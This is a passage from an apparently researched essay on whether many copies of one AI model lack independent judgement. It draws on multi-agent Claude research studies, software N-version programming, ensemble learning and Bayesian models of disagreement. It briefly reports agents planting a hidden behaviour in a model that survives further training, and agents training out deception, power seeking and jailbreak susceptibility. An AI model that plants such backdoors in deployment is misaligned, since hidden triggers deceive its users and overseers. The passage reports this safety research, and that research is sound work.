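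Two details suggest that communication was not the whole cause. The directed team used the same forum and stayed diverse, and the pool of ideas that Claude wrote before any agent had results to copy was already skewed towards self-training.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It involved only one team of each kind, and Wen and colleagues estimated their margins of error by resampling agents within a team, although those agents read one another's work. Using Claude to sort the ideas could also exaggerate the difference. An agent told to work on data filtering will tend to describe its ideas in those terms, and a sorter that relies on the description may put two similar methods in different families. However, the difference in final PGR doesn't depend on the sorting.

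Separate runs of the same task offer a cleaner test, because agents in one run cannot read what agents in another post. Some reruns of Claude teams, reported in August 2026, were strikingly alike. In one task, a team of agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that further training wouldn't remove it. The official score reached its maximum almost immediately, so the agents devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. In a rerun with one fewer agent, the team came to the same conclusion about the score, also built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

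In another task, the agents had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude. The two runs used different Claude models and different numbers of agents. Both teams examined the same software package for testing AI systems, calculated the percentage of its code changes that Claude had written, and made that figure their main evidence, though nobody had suggested it to them.

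This is thin evidence, because each task was rerun only once. Competent people would probably also have noticed that a score was stuck at its maximum. But the choice of the same unusual statistic is harder to explain by the task alone, and the agents in the two runs had no way to copy it from each other. Shared weights, or at least training by the same developer, seem to be enough to make separate teams take the same approach.

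### When different starting points wear off

A larger study, also from August 2026, found that the remedy that worked in April for copies that start out alike doesn't always work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models. These included deception, seeking power, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The agents in each team shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard.

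The teams proposed 1,601 methods in total, and one approach dominated for each kind of misbehaviour. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. The agents did respond to results, since on two of the ten problems they switched to a different approach midway, once it had begun to score better.

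Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on the relevant problem. They ran 30 teams that each started from one of these ideas and 30 teams that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

A smaller experiment on jailbreaks comes closest to the April comparison. Teams received no human idea, one idea shared by all five agents, or a different idea for each agent, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits across eight families of methods (about 3.7 effective ideas), compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8) for the teams with one. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits (1.3 effective ideas). The teams with no human idea scored slightly higher than the others, though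 the difference could be due to chance.

So different starting points kept a team diverse in April but not in August. The newer study has more runs, but the two differ in several ways that could explain the different results. The August agents received a complete proposal and were told to try it faithfully, then drop it if something else clearly did better. They could see on the leaderboard which approaches were doing best. They were also working on problems with an established literature, where one approach may have been the best available, while the April problem was more open. In Zollman's terms, the August agents had different but weak priors, and a few good results from a colleague were enough to overturn them.

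It is unclear whether the narrowing did any harm. In the ten main runs, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. A research community is supposed to reach agreement eventually, and these teams may have just done it quickly. But all three kinds of jailbreak team became equally narrow, so we can't tell from the experiment what a team that stayed broad would have found.

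In two additional runs, a separate model rejected any proposal it rated as not surprising enough, and the agents had to keep proposing until one passed. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the scores the agents were trying to raise, the more novel methods did better for sycophancy and equally well for power seeking. In a separate test, where an AI auditor held conversations with the trained models, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

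Claude could therefore produce less obvious methods that it had been passing over, and some of them were good. The agents had been limited by what they chose to pursue, and a simple filter partly removed that limit. People may have the same limit, since human ideas for the same two problems received novelty ratings of 36 and 41, slightly below those of the unfiltered agents. However, the judges were Claude models and might share Claude's notion of what is novel.

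The study also included one run on sycophancy without the forum. The agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 23.3% with the forum, but repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than that difference. Chen and colleagues compared only the runs' scores, so it remains unclear whether copies stay more diverse when they can't communicate.

### Copies that kept apart

Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFugue*, reached a more favourable conclusion about copies. They gave teams of up to eight instances of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the same difficult questions, each requiring a long chain of web searches. Whenever an instance had accumulated a certain amount of text, another model condensed it into a short note about what that instance had established, tried and ruled out. The other instances could see these notes and ask for details.

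The agents' average accuracy rose with team size and levelled off at about five agents. The gap between the most and least accurate agents stayed wide even in the team of eight, so Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents' lines of search remained diverse. This is weak evidence, because agents pursuing different ideas can be equally accurate, and agents pursuing the same idea can differ in accuracy by luck. With only 100 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about ten percentage points between the most and least accurate of eight equally good agents.

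They also found, more convincingly, that the team's coverage grew with its size and stayed above the accuracy of its chosen answer. Some agents were therefore finding correct answers that others had missed. In one run, the agents had to find out when a nineteenth-century store in Shanghai was founded. Three agents answered 1885, 1848 and 1853, and only the last was right. The successful agent had read another agent's note listing the stores already ruled out, with the reasons, and then followed a line of search that the note's writer had identified but not pursued.

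Notes can also push agents towards the same answer. Another question described a historic building that had served as a prison. The agents' notes repeatedly recorded that a site in Texas was the only one that matched an unusual clue about a professor's son, but also that it failed several other requirements. The team chose it anyway, and the correct answer was Fort Henry. Hu and colleagues warn that if many agents keep reading the same prominent notes, they may converge too early. Sharing dead ends seems safer than sharing favourites, because a list of failures gives the next agent a reason to try something new.

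These results probably differ from the August ones because the tasks were different. In a web search, each agent's early choice of search terms leads it to different pages, so the variety comes from the environment rather than the weights. Chen's agents began with the same literature survey and then watched the same leaderboard, so they had little reason to disagree.

Hu and colleagues also built mixed teams by adding three other models to Qwen one at a time. These teams gained more from each additional member, and a team of at most four matched the coverage of eight copies. But much of the gain could have come from ability, because two of the added models were far better than Qwen on their own. The strongest, Kimi-K2.5, answered 60.6% of such questions correctly, compared with 36.0% for Qwen.

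### One person asked twice

Psychologists have studied a human version of the problem. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each one. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, but the improvement was only about a tenth of what they would have gained by averaging with someone else's guess. When Vul and Pashler waited three weeks before asking again, that fraction rose to about a third. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) note that later studies replicated the benefit of waiting.

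These fractions correspond roughly to error correlations. If different people's errors were independent, a second guess worth a tenth as much as another person's would imply a correlation of 0.9 between the errors of the person's two guesses, and one worth a third as much would imply 0.67. At 0.67, by the formula for the effective number, one person's guesses are worth at most 1.5 people's, however many guesses that person makes.

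A much larger study, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), supports a similar conclusion. It analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions to estimate the number of objects in a container. Averaging many guesses from one person was hardly ever better than averaging two guesses from different people.

Waiting presumably helps because people partly forget their first guess and the reasoning behind it. A new instance of a model has never seen another instance's answer, so it gets this benefit without the delay. But a person who has forgotten a guess still has the same knowledge and habits of thought, and a new instance shares both with the other instances. We can't infer the error correlation between two copies of a model from the human results, and it might be higher or lower than 0.67. The results do suggest that asking the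 same mind again stops being useful after fairly few attempts, even when it starts afresh each time.

### Sixteen copies against two different models

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven question sets covering arithmetic, logic, medicine and common sense. They used three small open models from different developers. Some teams were copies of one model, and others mixed the three. In some teams, each agent also had its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

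Adding copies with identical instructions soon stopped helping, typically after about four. Sixteen of them reached an average accuracy of 65.3% when they voted on the answer, while two agents with different models and different personas reached 67.7%. The gains from the two kinds of variety were very unequal:

| Team, with agents voting | Agents needed to match sixteen identical copies | Best accuracy at any size |
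|---|---|---|
| Copies with identical instructions | 16 | 65.5% |
| Copies with different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models with identical instructions | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models with different personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple mathematical model in which each independent source of evidence has a probability α of revealing any given piece of missing information. After K sources, the expected share of uncertainty remaining is at most (1 − α)^K. With α = 0.3, four sources leave at most 24% and eight leave at most 6%. On this account, a sixteenth copy adds little because it is hardly a new source. But the model takes the number of independent sources as given, so the evidence that copies supply few of them comes from the experiments.

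The comparison of two mixed agents with sixteen identical copies is less dramatic than it sounds, because the figure for identical copies is an average over the three models. The mixed pair beat a typical model, but not necessarily the best one. Yang and colleagues compared mixed teams with copies of the best single model on one set of logic questions, giving personas to all the agents. When the agents debated before answering, two mixed agents did slightly worse than two copies of the best model, but larger mixed teams did better. When the agents voted without debating, the mixed teams led at sizes of 2, 8 and 12 and trailed by less than two percentage points at 4 and 16.

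The three models are also far weaker than current ones, with seven or eight billion parameters each. A test with a commercial model, gpt-5-mini, adds little evidence. Two copies voting without personas got none of the logic questions right, and two with personas got 36% right. A model this capable probably scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the expected form, and the personas may have happened to fix that.

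Yang and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' written reasoning was, using a score mathematically the same as the Vendi score. On a set of science questions, giving copies different personas raised this score from 1.20 to 1.35, but raised accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Mixing models without personas raised the score only to 1.25, but raised accuracy to 83.8%. A possible explanation is that copies with different personas write differently but still make mostly the same mistakes.

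## Shared training and architecture, and what separate training runs change

Personas don't change a model's weights, which may be why they had so little effect on the copies' mistakes. If so, a system may have to train its parts differently for them to make different mistakes.

### The blind-spot argument

The pessimistic view of a single system rests on three premises:

1. Every copy of a model comes from the same training.
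2. Training can leave a model with a mistaken assumption, or with almost no chance of thinking of some correct hypothesis, and every copy then has the same gap.
3. Adding more copies doesn't correct an error that all of them share.

There is therefore a limit to what a system can gain by running more copies of itself. Personas, assigned directions and internal teams raise that limit only if they change what the copies believe or can think of.

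Copies share their training by definition, and few would deny that training can leave gaps. The claim about adding copies needs more support, because a theorem seems to contradict it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 100,000 voters is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

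Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) argue in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that real voters are hardly ever independent in the way the theorem requires. They imagine a government in late 2007 that asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming, without letting them talk to each other. The economists still read the same published figures and rely on the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong, and asking more of them won't help. Their judgements are independent only in the weaker sense that, once we hold fixed everything that influences all of them, knowing one economist is wrong doesn't help us predict whether another is.

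On this account, a question is easy if the shared circumstances leave each voter more likely to be right than wrong, and difficult if they leave each voter more likely to be wrong. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on easy questions and almost certain to be wrong on difficult ones. Its overall reliability therefore approaches

P(easy) + ½ P(borderline),

where a borderline question is one on which each voter has exactly an even chance. If 80% of questions are easy and the rest are difficult, the majority's reliability settles at 80%, however many economists the government adds.

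Adding voters can even make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose each voter gets the easy half of the questions right 99% of the time and the difficult half right 49% of the time. One voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a very large group is right only 50% of the time, because its majority gets every difficult question wrong.

Copies of a model that receive the same question don't answer independently, because their shared training influences all their answers. A vote among a million of them would almost always return whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, a vote is more likely to return it than a single copy is.

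But the theorem concerns votes taken under fixed circumstances, and research can change the circumstances. A million copies that trusted Palmer's stain would agree that the stomach contains no bacteria. If one of them tried a better stain, it could show the others new evidence, and they could all change their minds. So a shared error survives for long only if it also stops the copies from looking for evidence against it or recognising that evidence when they see it. This could easily happen with a hypothesis that no copy would ever propose, and more copies don't help in that case, as the coverage calculation showed.

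The argument also applies to people. Gastroenterologists read the same journals and learned from the same textbooks, which limited the diversity of their hypotheses. The important questions are how much lower that limit is for one system, and whether its owner can raise it by training several different models instead of copying one.

### Why separate work produces shared failures

Software engineers have studied a similar problem since the late 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the output that most versions agree on. Engineers hoped that teams that didn't communicate would make unrelated mistakes.

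Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this hope fails even if the teams work in perfect isolation. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the reasoning step by step. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Because the teams work separately, the chance that two programs both fail on that particular input is θ(x)². To get the joint failure rate in use, we average this over all the inputs that the programs will meet. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

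chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only (average of θ)². The variance of θ is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in a real problem. Two programs will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose a program calculates angles half the time and distances the other half. Programs written by method A have a 20% chance of failing on any angle and never fail on distances, so they fail 10% of the time overall. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. They actually fail together on 20% × 20% = 4% of angles and on no distances, or 2% of the time overall. The extra 1% is the variance of θ, since its two values, 0.2 and 0, each lie 0.1 from their average.

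Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. With failure chances θ_A and θ_B for the two methods,

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose programs written by method B never fail on angles and have a 20% chance of failing on any distance. Like A's programs, they fail 10% of the time overall, but a program written by A and one written by B never fail on the same input.

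| Two programs | Both fail on an angle | Both fail on a distance | Both fail overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both written by method A | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Equal difficulty, so independent failures | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One written by A, one by B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deliberate differences can thus do better than independence, which isolation alone can never do.

Copies of a model with the same instructions are like programs written by one method. The error correlation between two copies is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. For method A this is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11, so the formula for the effective number implies that any number of copies is equivalent to at most nine independent reasoners. If the copies instead share a complete blind spot, so that all of them fail on the same tenth of the inputs and none fails on the rest, the average failure rate is still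 10%, but the correlation is 1, and a million copies are equivalent to one reasoner.

Real methods are unlikely to complement each other as neatly as A and B. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in data from one experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the joint failure rates of a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs.

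But a mixed pair can still be worse than two programs written by the better method. If B failed on 30% of angles and 90% of distances, it would be very different from A, but a mixed pair would fail together 3% of the time, compared with 2% for two A programs. Mixing three equally reliable methods can also make a majority vote less accurate, for the same reason that three reasoners who were each right on a different question were outvoted on all three.

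### Twenty-seven students and forty-eight coding agents

The classic experiment on independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random cases.

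Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 joint failures would be expected, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Several shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when they form an angle of zero, but forgot that they also do when the angle is 180 degrees. The programmer most experienced with this kind of software made several mistakes that others also made.

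About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may have already removed the mistakes unique to one program and left the common ones. If so, heavy testing makes a group of reasoners both more accurate and less independent.

So even people with separate minds and different educations were far from independent, and requiring independence of an AI system would be unreasonable. Littlewood and colleagues report that voting still helped. Groups of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

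Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial 200 tests. In the million main test cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. This ratio is lower than the students', but it isn't evidence that the agents were more independent, because most of the 115 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times and so would often coincide with others by chance. The 17 Rust programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

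Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in agents from several companies, though none of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed.

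When Ron and colleagues had the programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups still failed in 419 cases, because at least two of their three members failed in each case.

### Repeated attempts and different models

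The coding agents each wrote one program per language, so that experiment couldn't compare repeated attempts by one model with attempts by different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three kinds of prompt, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. They then calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what fraction of that improvement the vote achieved.

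In groups of five programs, voting achieved 24% of the possible improvement when one model wrote all five, and 44% when the programs came from different models. Varying the prompts made little difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional or creative solutions. Groups with different prompts achieved 44%, and groups with a single prompt achieved 42%. Across all groups of five, voting raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%. These figures imply that voting would have raised it to about 95% if the programs had failed independently.

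Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, and the gap between using one model and using several was also wider on these cases. Copies of a model may therefore be least independent on unusual problems, where a second opinion would be most useful.

However, the groups written by one model were more reliable in absolute terms, at 94% compared with 91% for mixed groups. This is probably because the strongest models had the most programs left after the basic tests, and so supplied more of the single-model groups. An owner with one excellent model could therefore lose more by mixing in worse ones than it gains from their different mistakes. Since the twelve models came from several companies, the experiment doesn't show how much variety one owner could create.

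### What to change in training

Older research on image recognition gives the clearest evidence about which parts of training matter. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 models that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard test. They took one typical model, ResNet-50, and paired it with models that differed from it in progressively more basic ways:

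- the random numbers from which training started
- training settings, such as how fast the weights change
- architecture, meaning how the model's calculations are arranged
- the objective that training rewards
- the training data

The comparison mostly used models with an accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that differences in quality would not confuse the results. The share of photographs that only one model of a pair classified correctly was smallest when the same training was rerun from new random numbers. It was larger when the two models had different architectures, and largest when they had different training data, especially if their objectives also differed.

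ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the photographs correctly. ALIGN, trained on a separately collected dataset with a different objective, classified 75.5% correctly. Combined, they reached 83.4%. The combination used the more confident model's answer for each photograph, and when two models had been trained on different data, each tended to be more confident on the photographs that only it got right. CLIP, also trained on different data, did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects and worse on nature. This resembles methods A and B, although the models still shared many errors.

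One company could have produced the ResNet-50 and ALIGN pair, since Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues worked at Google and ALIGN was a Google model. Models with the same owner therefore don't have to share their errors, as long as the owner trains them on different data. Weaker models can also be worth training. Combining a model that was 82.9% accurate only with models that scored 77.4% or less raised accuracy to as much as 86.7%.

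Forcing models to differ without changing the data has achieved less. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained image models one after another and penalised each for processing images the way its predecessors did. The models became very different internally, but the overlap between two models' errors fell only from 52 to about 45, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is complete overlap. The accuracy of a pair rose from 95.4% to at most 95.7%. Two models can apparently process an image differently and still make the same mistake.

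### How deep the similarity goes in language models

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Pretraining a large model is very expensive, so an owner that wants many varied models has good reason to pretrain once and vary only the later stages.

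In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated which stage of training makes a model's answers so alike. They gave two families of models the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. Answers were already very similar after the models had learned to follow instructions, and training on people's preferences increased the similarity only a little. Learning to follow instructions had therefore either caused the similarity or exposed preferences already in the base model.

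To find out, they trained a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples of instructions and answers. Thirty of these answered requests for a metaphor, but none dealt with the five topics they planned to test. For four of the five topics, the trained model still gave one metaphor clearly more often than any other. They then added one training example for each topic. When the example used the model's most common metaphor, that metaphor made up between 48% and 92% of its answers. When the example was a strange comparison with food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it.

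The base Llama model also had favourites before any further training. When its answer began with a cheerful phrase typical of an AI assistant, it compared time to a river in 87% of cases. Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training can reveal and strengthen a model's preferences but doesn't introduce them. On this view, an owner who trains a hundred variants of one base model should expect them to have much in common.

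Some of their results, however, suggest that training can change a model's preferences. Repeating the sandwich example five to seven times was enough to teach it, which is very little by the standards of commercial training, so a developer who wanted to change a preference probably could. Further training also sometimes displaced the base model's favourite metaphor. And when Fortier and colleagues asked base models to complete a sentence, the metaphors were much more varied. A base model may contain several sets of preferences, with later training determining which one dominates.

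Separate pretraining changed some of the most common metaphors but not others. Given the same cheerful opening, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, two base models from other developers, usually produced a metaphor of time as a thief. But in the outputs of all three models, the most common metaphor for doubt was a shadow and the most common for language was a bridge. The study is only weak evidence about blind spots in research, because it covered small models and five topics, and a predictable metaphor isn't a mistake.

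None of these studies pretrained several language models on deliberately different data and then compared their errors, which would be the most useful test for a single owner. The image results suggest that different data would help. But language models learn from human writing, and different documents often share assumptions. For example, two models trained on separate halves of the 1970s medical literature would both have learned from texts saying that acid causes ulcers.

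### When a model contradicts the experts

Two mathematical results from 2026 show that models can overturn an idea that experts had long found plausible. Models would rarely do this if they simply inherited the opinions in their training data.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. If the points form a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow much faster. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

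By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial function can always reverse the first. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, also from July 2026, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

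Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades without solving them, so the models can't have read the answers. These results therefore refute a crude version of the blind-spot argument, in which a model can only rearrange the opinions it was trained on.

But the results are weaker evidence about hypotheses that a model would never propose. Anyone who works on a conjecture knows that it may be false, so the models didn't have to think of that possibility. They found constructions that people had missed, which is a real achievement, but somebody else had already posed the question, and in much of science the difficult step is noticing that there is a question.

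Right answers are also unusually easy to recognise in mathematics, so even copies with highly correlated errors can succeed if any of them is occasionally right. By contrast, reading the bacterial theory of ulcers was not enough to confirm it.

Finally, these models contradicted human opinions, whereas the blind-spot argument is about errors that copies of a model share. A model could disagree with every living mathematician while all its copies agreed. Its successes can't reveal what its copies all miss. A better test would collect the problems that every copy of a model had failed to solve and count how many a separately trained model of similar ability could solve.

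## Deliberately varied priors and assigned commitments

Training several models on different data is expensive. Giving copies of one model different starting beliefs might provide some of the same benefit and be less expensive. The simplest way is to tell one instance to treat the bacterial theory of ulcers as probably right and another to treat it as probably wrong. The developer could also give the instances different reading lists, or train variants further on texts that favour different theories. Language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so none of these methods would set a precise probability. But considering an ideal reasoner who does follow the rule gives an idea of how long such differences can last.

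### How fast assigned beliefs wear off

One instance might be an optimist that gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and another a sceptic that gives it 0.1. Both see the same evidence, and each item is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each item therefore doubles the odds that each instance gives the hypothesis. After six items, the optimist, who starts at 9 to 1, reaches 576 to 1, and the sceptic, who starts at 1 to 9, reaches 64 to 9.

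| Items seen | Optimist | Sceptic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If each instance works on whichever hypothesis it thinks more likely, the sceptic switches to the optimist's hypothesis after only four items of evidence. Four misleading items would likewise make the optimist abandon a true hypothesis. To keep working on it after twenty misleading items, the optimist would need starting odds of more than a million to one, far more extreme than the firm priors in Zollman's model. The system could prolong the disagreement by withholding evidence, but then each instance would know less than the system does.

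David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this fading is very general. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) gives a plain version of their result, in which two reasoners who watch the same sequence of events will come to agree about its future if they agree on which events are possible. The exact condition is absolute continuity. One reasoner's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to another's if she gives probability zero to every event that the other gives probability zero. She then assigns probability 1 to the claim that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink towards zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both reasoners do.

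The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch tosses of the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic initially expects heads 11% of the time and the optimist 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event has fallen only from 99 percentage points to 23. (A different theorem guarantees agreement when the coin's bias is fixed, as it is here.) Reasoners can therefore agree about the result of the next experiment long before they agree about everything that follows from a theory.

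An instance that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero will never come to believe it, whatever evidence it sees, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Even a prior of one in a trillion, by contrast, rises to roughly even odds after forty items of two-to-one evidence. The system could use zero priors to create permanent disagreement, but they are useless for transient diversity, which has to give way once the evidence is good enough.

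Agreement also doesn't imply truth. Suppose one instance strongly favours acid as the cause of ulcers, another strongly favours stress, and both rule out everything else. Given the same evidence, they will converge on whichever of the two fits it better, and neither will ever conclude that bacteria are the cause.

Differences last longer when they concern what the evidence means. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two instances give even odds that a sample contains bacteria, and both think a dye is equally likely to turn blue or stay clear. One is 90% confident that blue indicates bacteria, and the other is 90% confident that blue indicates their absence. When the dye turns blue, both reason correctly, but the first instance's probability for bacteria rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the second's falls to 0.1.

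A system could use this by varying how much its instances trust methods and instruments, as well as theories. An instance that doubted Palmer's stain would have learned little from his failure to find bacteria. Instances that disagreed about the stain could also settle the question by testing it.

### Fixed random seeds

Withholding evidence and hardening priors both keep instances diverse by making them respond less to what the system knows. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that avoids this drawback. In reinforcement learning, software agents learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In their set-up, many agents explore the same unknown environment in parallel and share all their data immediately. They argue that efficient exploration requires adaptivity (each agent uses new data as they arrive),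 commitment (each agent carries through a plan that takes many steps to yield results) and diversity (the agents divide up what there is to learn).

Their method is called seed sampling. All the agents share one set of beliefs, which they update on everybody's data. At the start each agent also draws a random number, its seed, and keeps it. The agent then acts on its own version of the shared beliefs, which the seed pushes up or down within the range that the evidence still allows. In the simplest case,

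value the agent acts on = shared estimate + seed × shared uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is a standard deviation and the seeds come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For example, suppose a familiar method is known to yield 60, while the shared estimate for a new one is 50 with an uncertainty of 10. An agent with a seed of 1.5 acts as if the new method yields 65, so it tries it. An agent with a seed of −1 acts as if it yields 40 and stays with the familiar one. About 16% of the agents have seeds above 1 and start on the new method, which matches the probability that the shared beliefs give to its being better. If their results raise the estimate to 55 and cut the uncertainty to 2, the agent with the seed of 1.5 acts as if the new method yields 58 and switches back, and only about 0.6% of agents would still choose the new method. Even though the agents share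 all their results, they disagree while the question is open, and the disagreement fades as the evidence settles it.

A million copies with one shared prior can therefore make different choices, whereas in Zollman's model they would all make the same one. They need only a shared measure of their uncertainty and a different random number for each copy.

Each agent has to keep its seed fixed rather than draw a new random version of the shared beliefs at every step. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy compared the two methods in a corridor of 100 positions, with a large reward at one end, an equally large penalty at the other and a small penalty for most steps in between. Agents start in the middle, not knowing which end is which, and all of them learn the answer when any agent reaches either end. An agent with a fixed seed walks to one end. An agent that redraws its beliefs at every step is as likely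 to turn back as to go on, and in the 150 steps allowed it would rarely get more than 25 positions from the start. Adding more of these agents didn't improve their average result.

They also tested agents that all act on the most optimistic beliefs the evidence allows. These agents keep to their plans, but their plans are all the same. Given ten routes with unknown rewards, they all took the route with the most uncertain reward until they had learned enough about it, then moved to the next. It took 100,000 of them to match the average result of 100 agents with seeds.

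In a harder test, 10,000 agents searched for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. The reward missed by not always taking the best path was 49.9% higher for optimistic agents than for agents with fixed seeds, and 191% higher for agents that kept redrawing. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar pattern in a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where methods that lacked any of the three properties improved much more slowly as the number of agents grew, or not at all.

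Research is more like the corridor than like choosing between two drugs, because a project may produce nothing of value for months. Instances that reconsidered the whole field every morning might never finish a project. Wen and colleagues assigned research directions to their Claude agents, and these directions worked somewhat like seeds, though no formula linked them to the agents' uncertainty.

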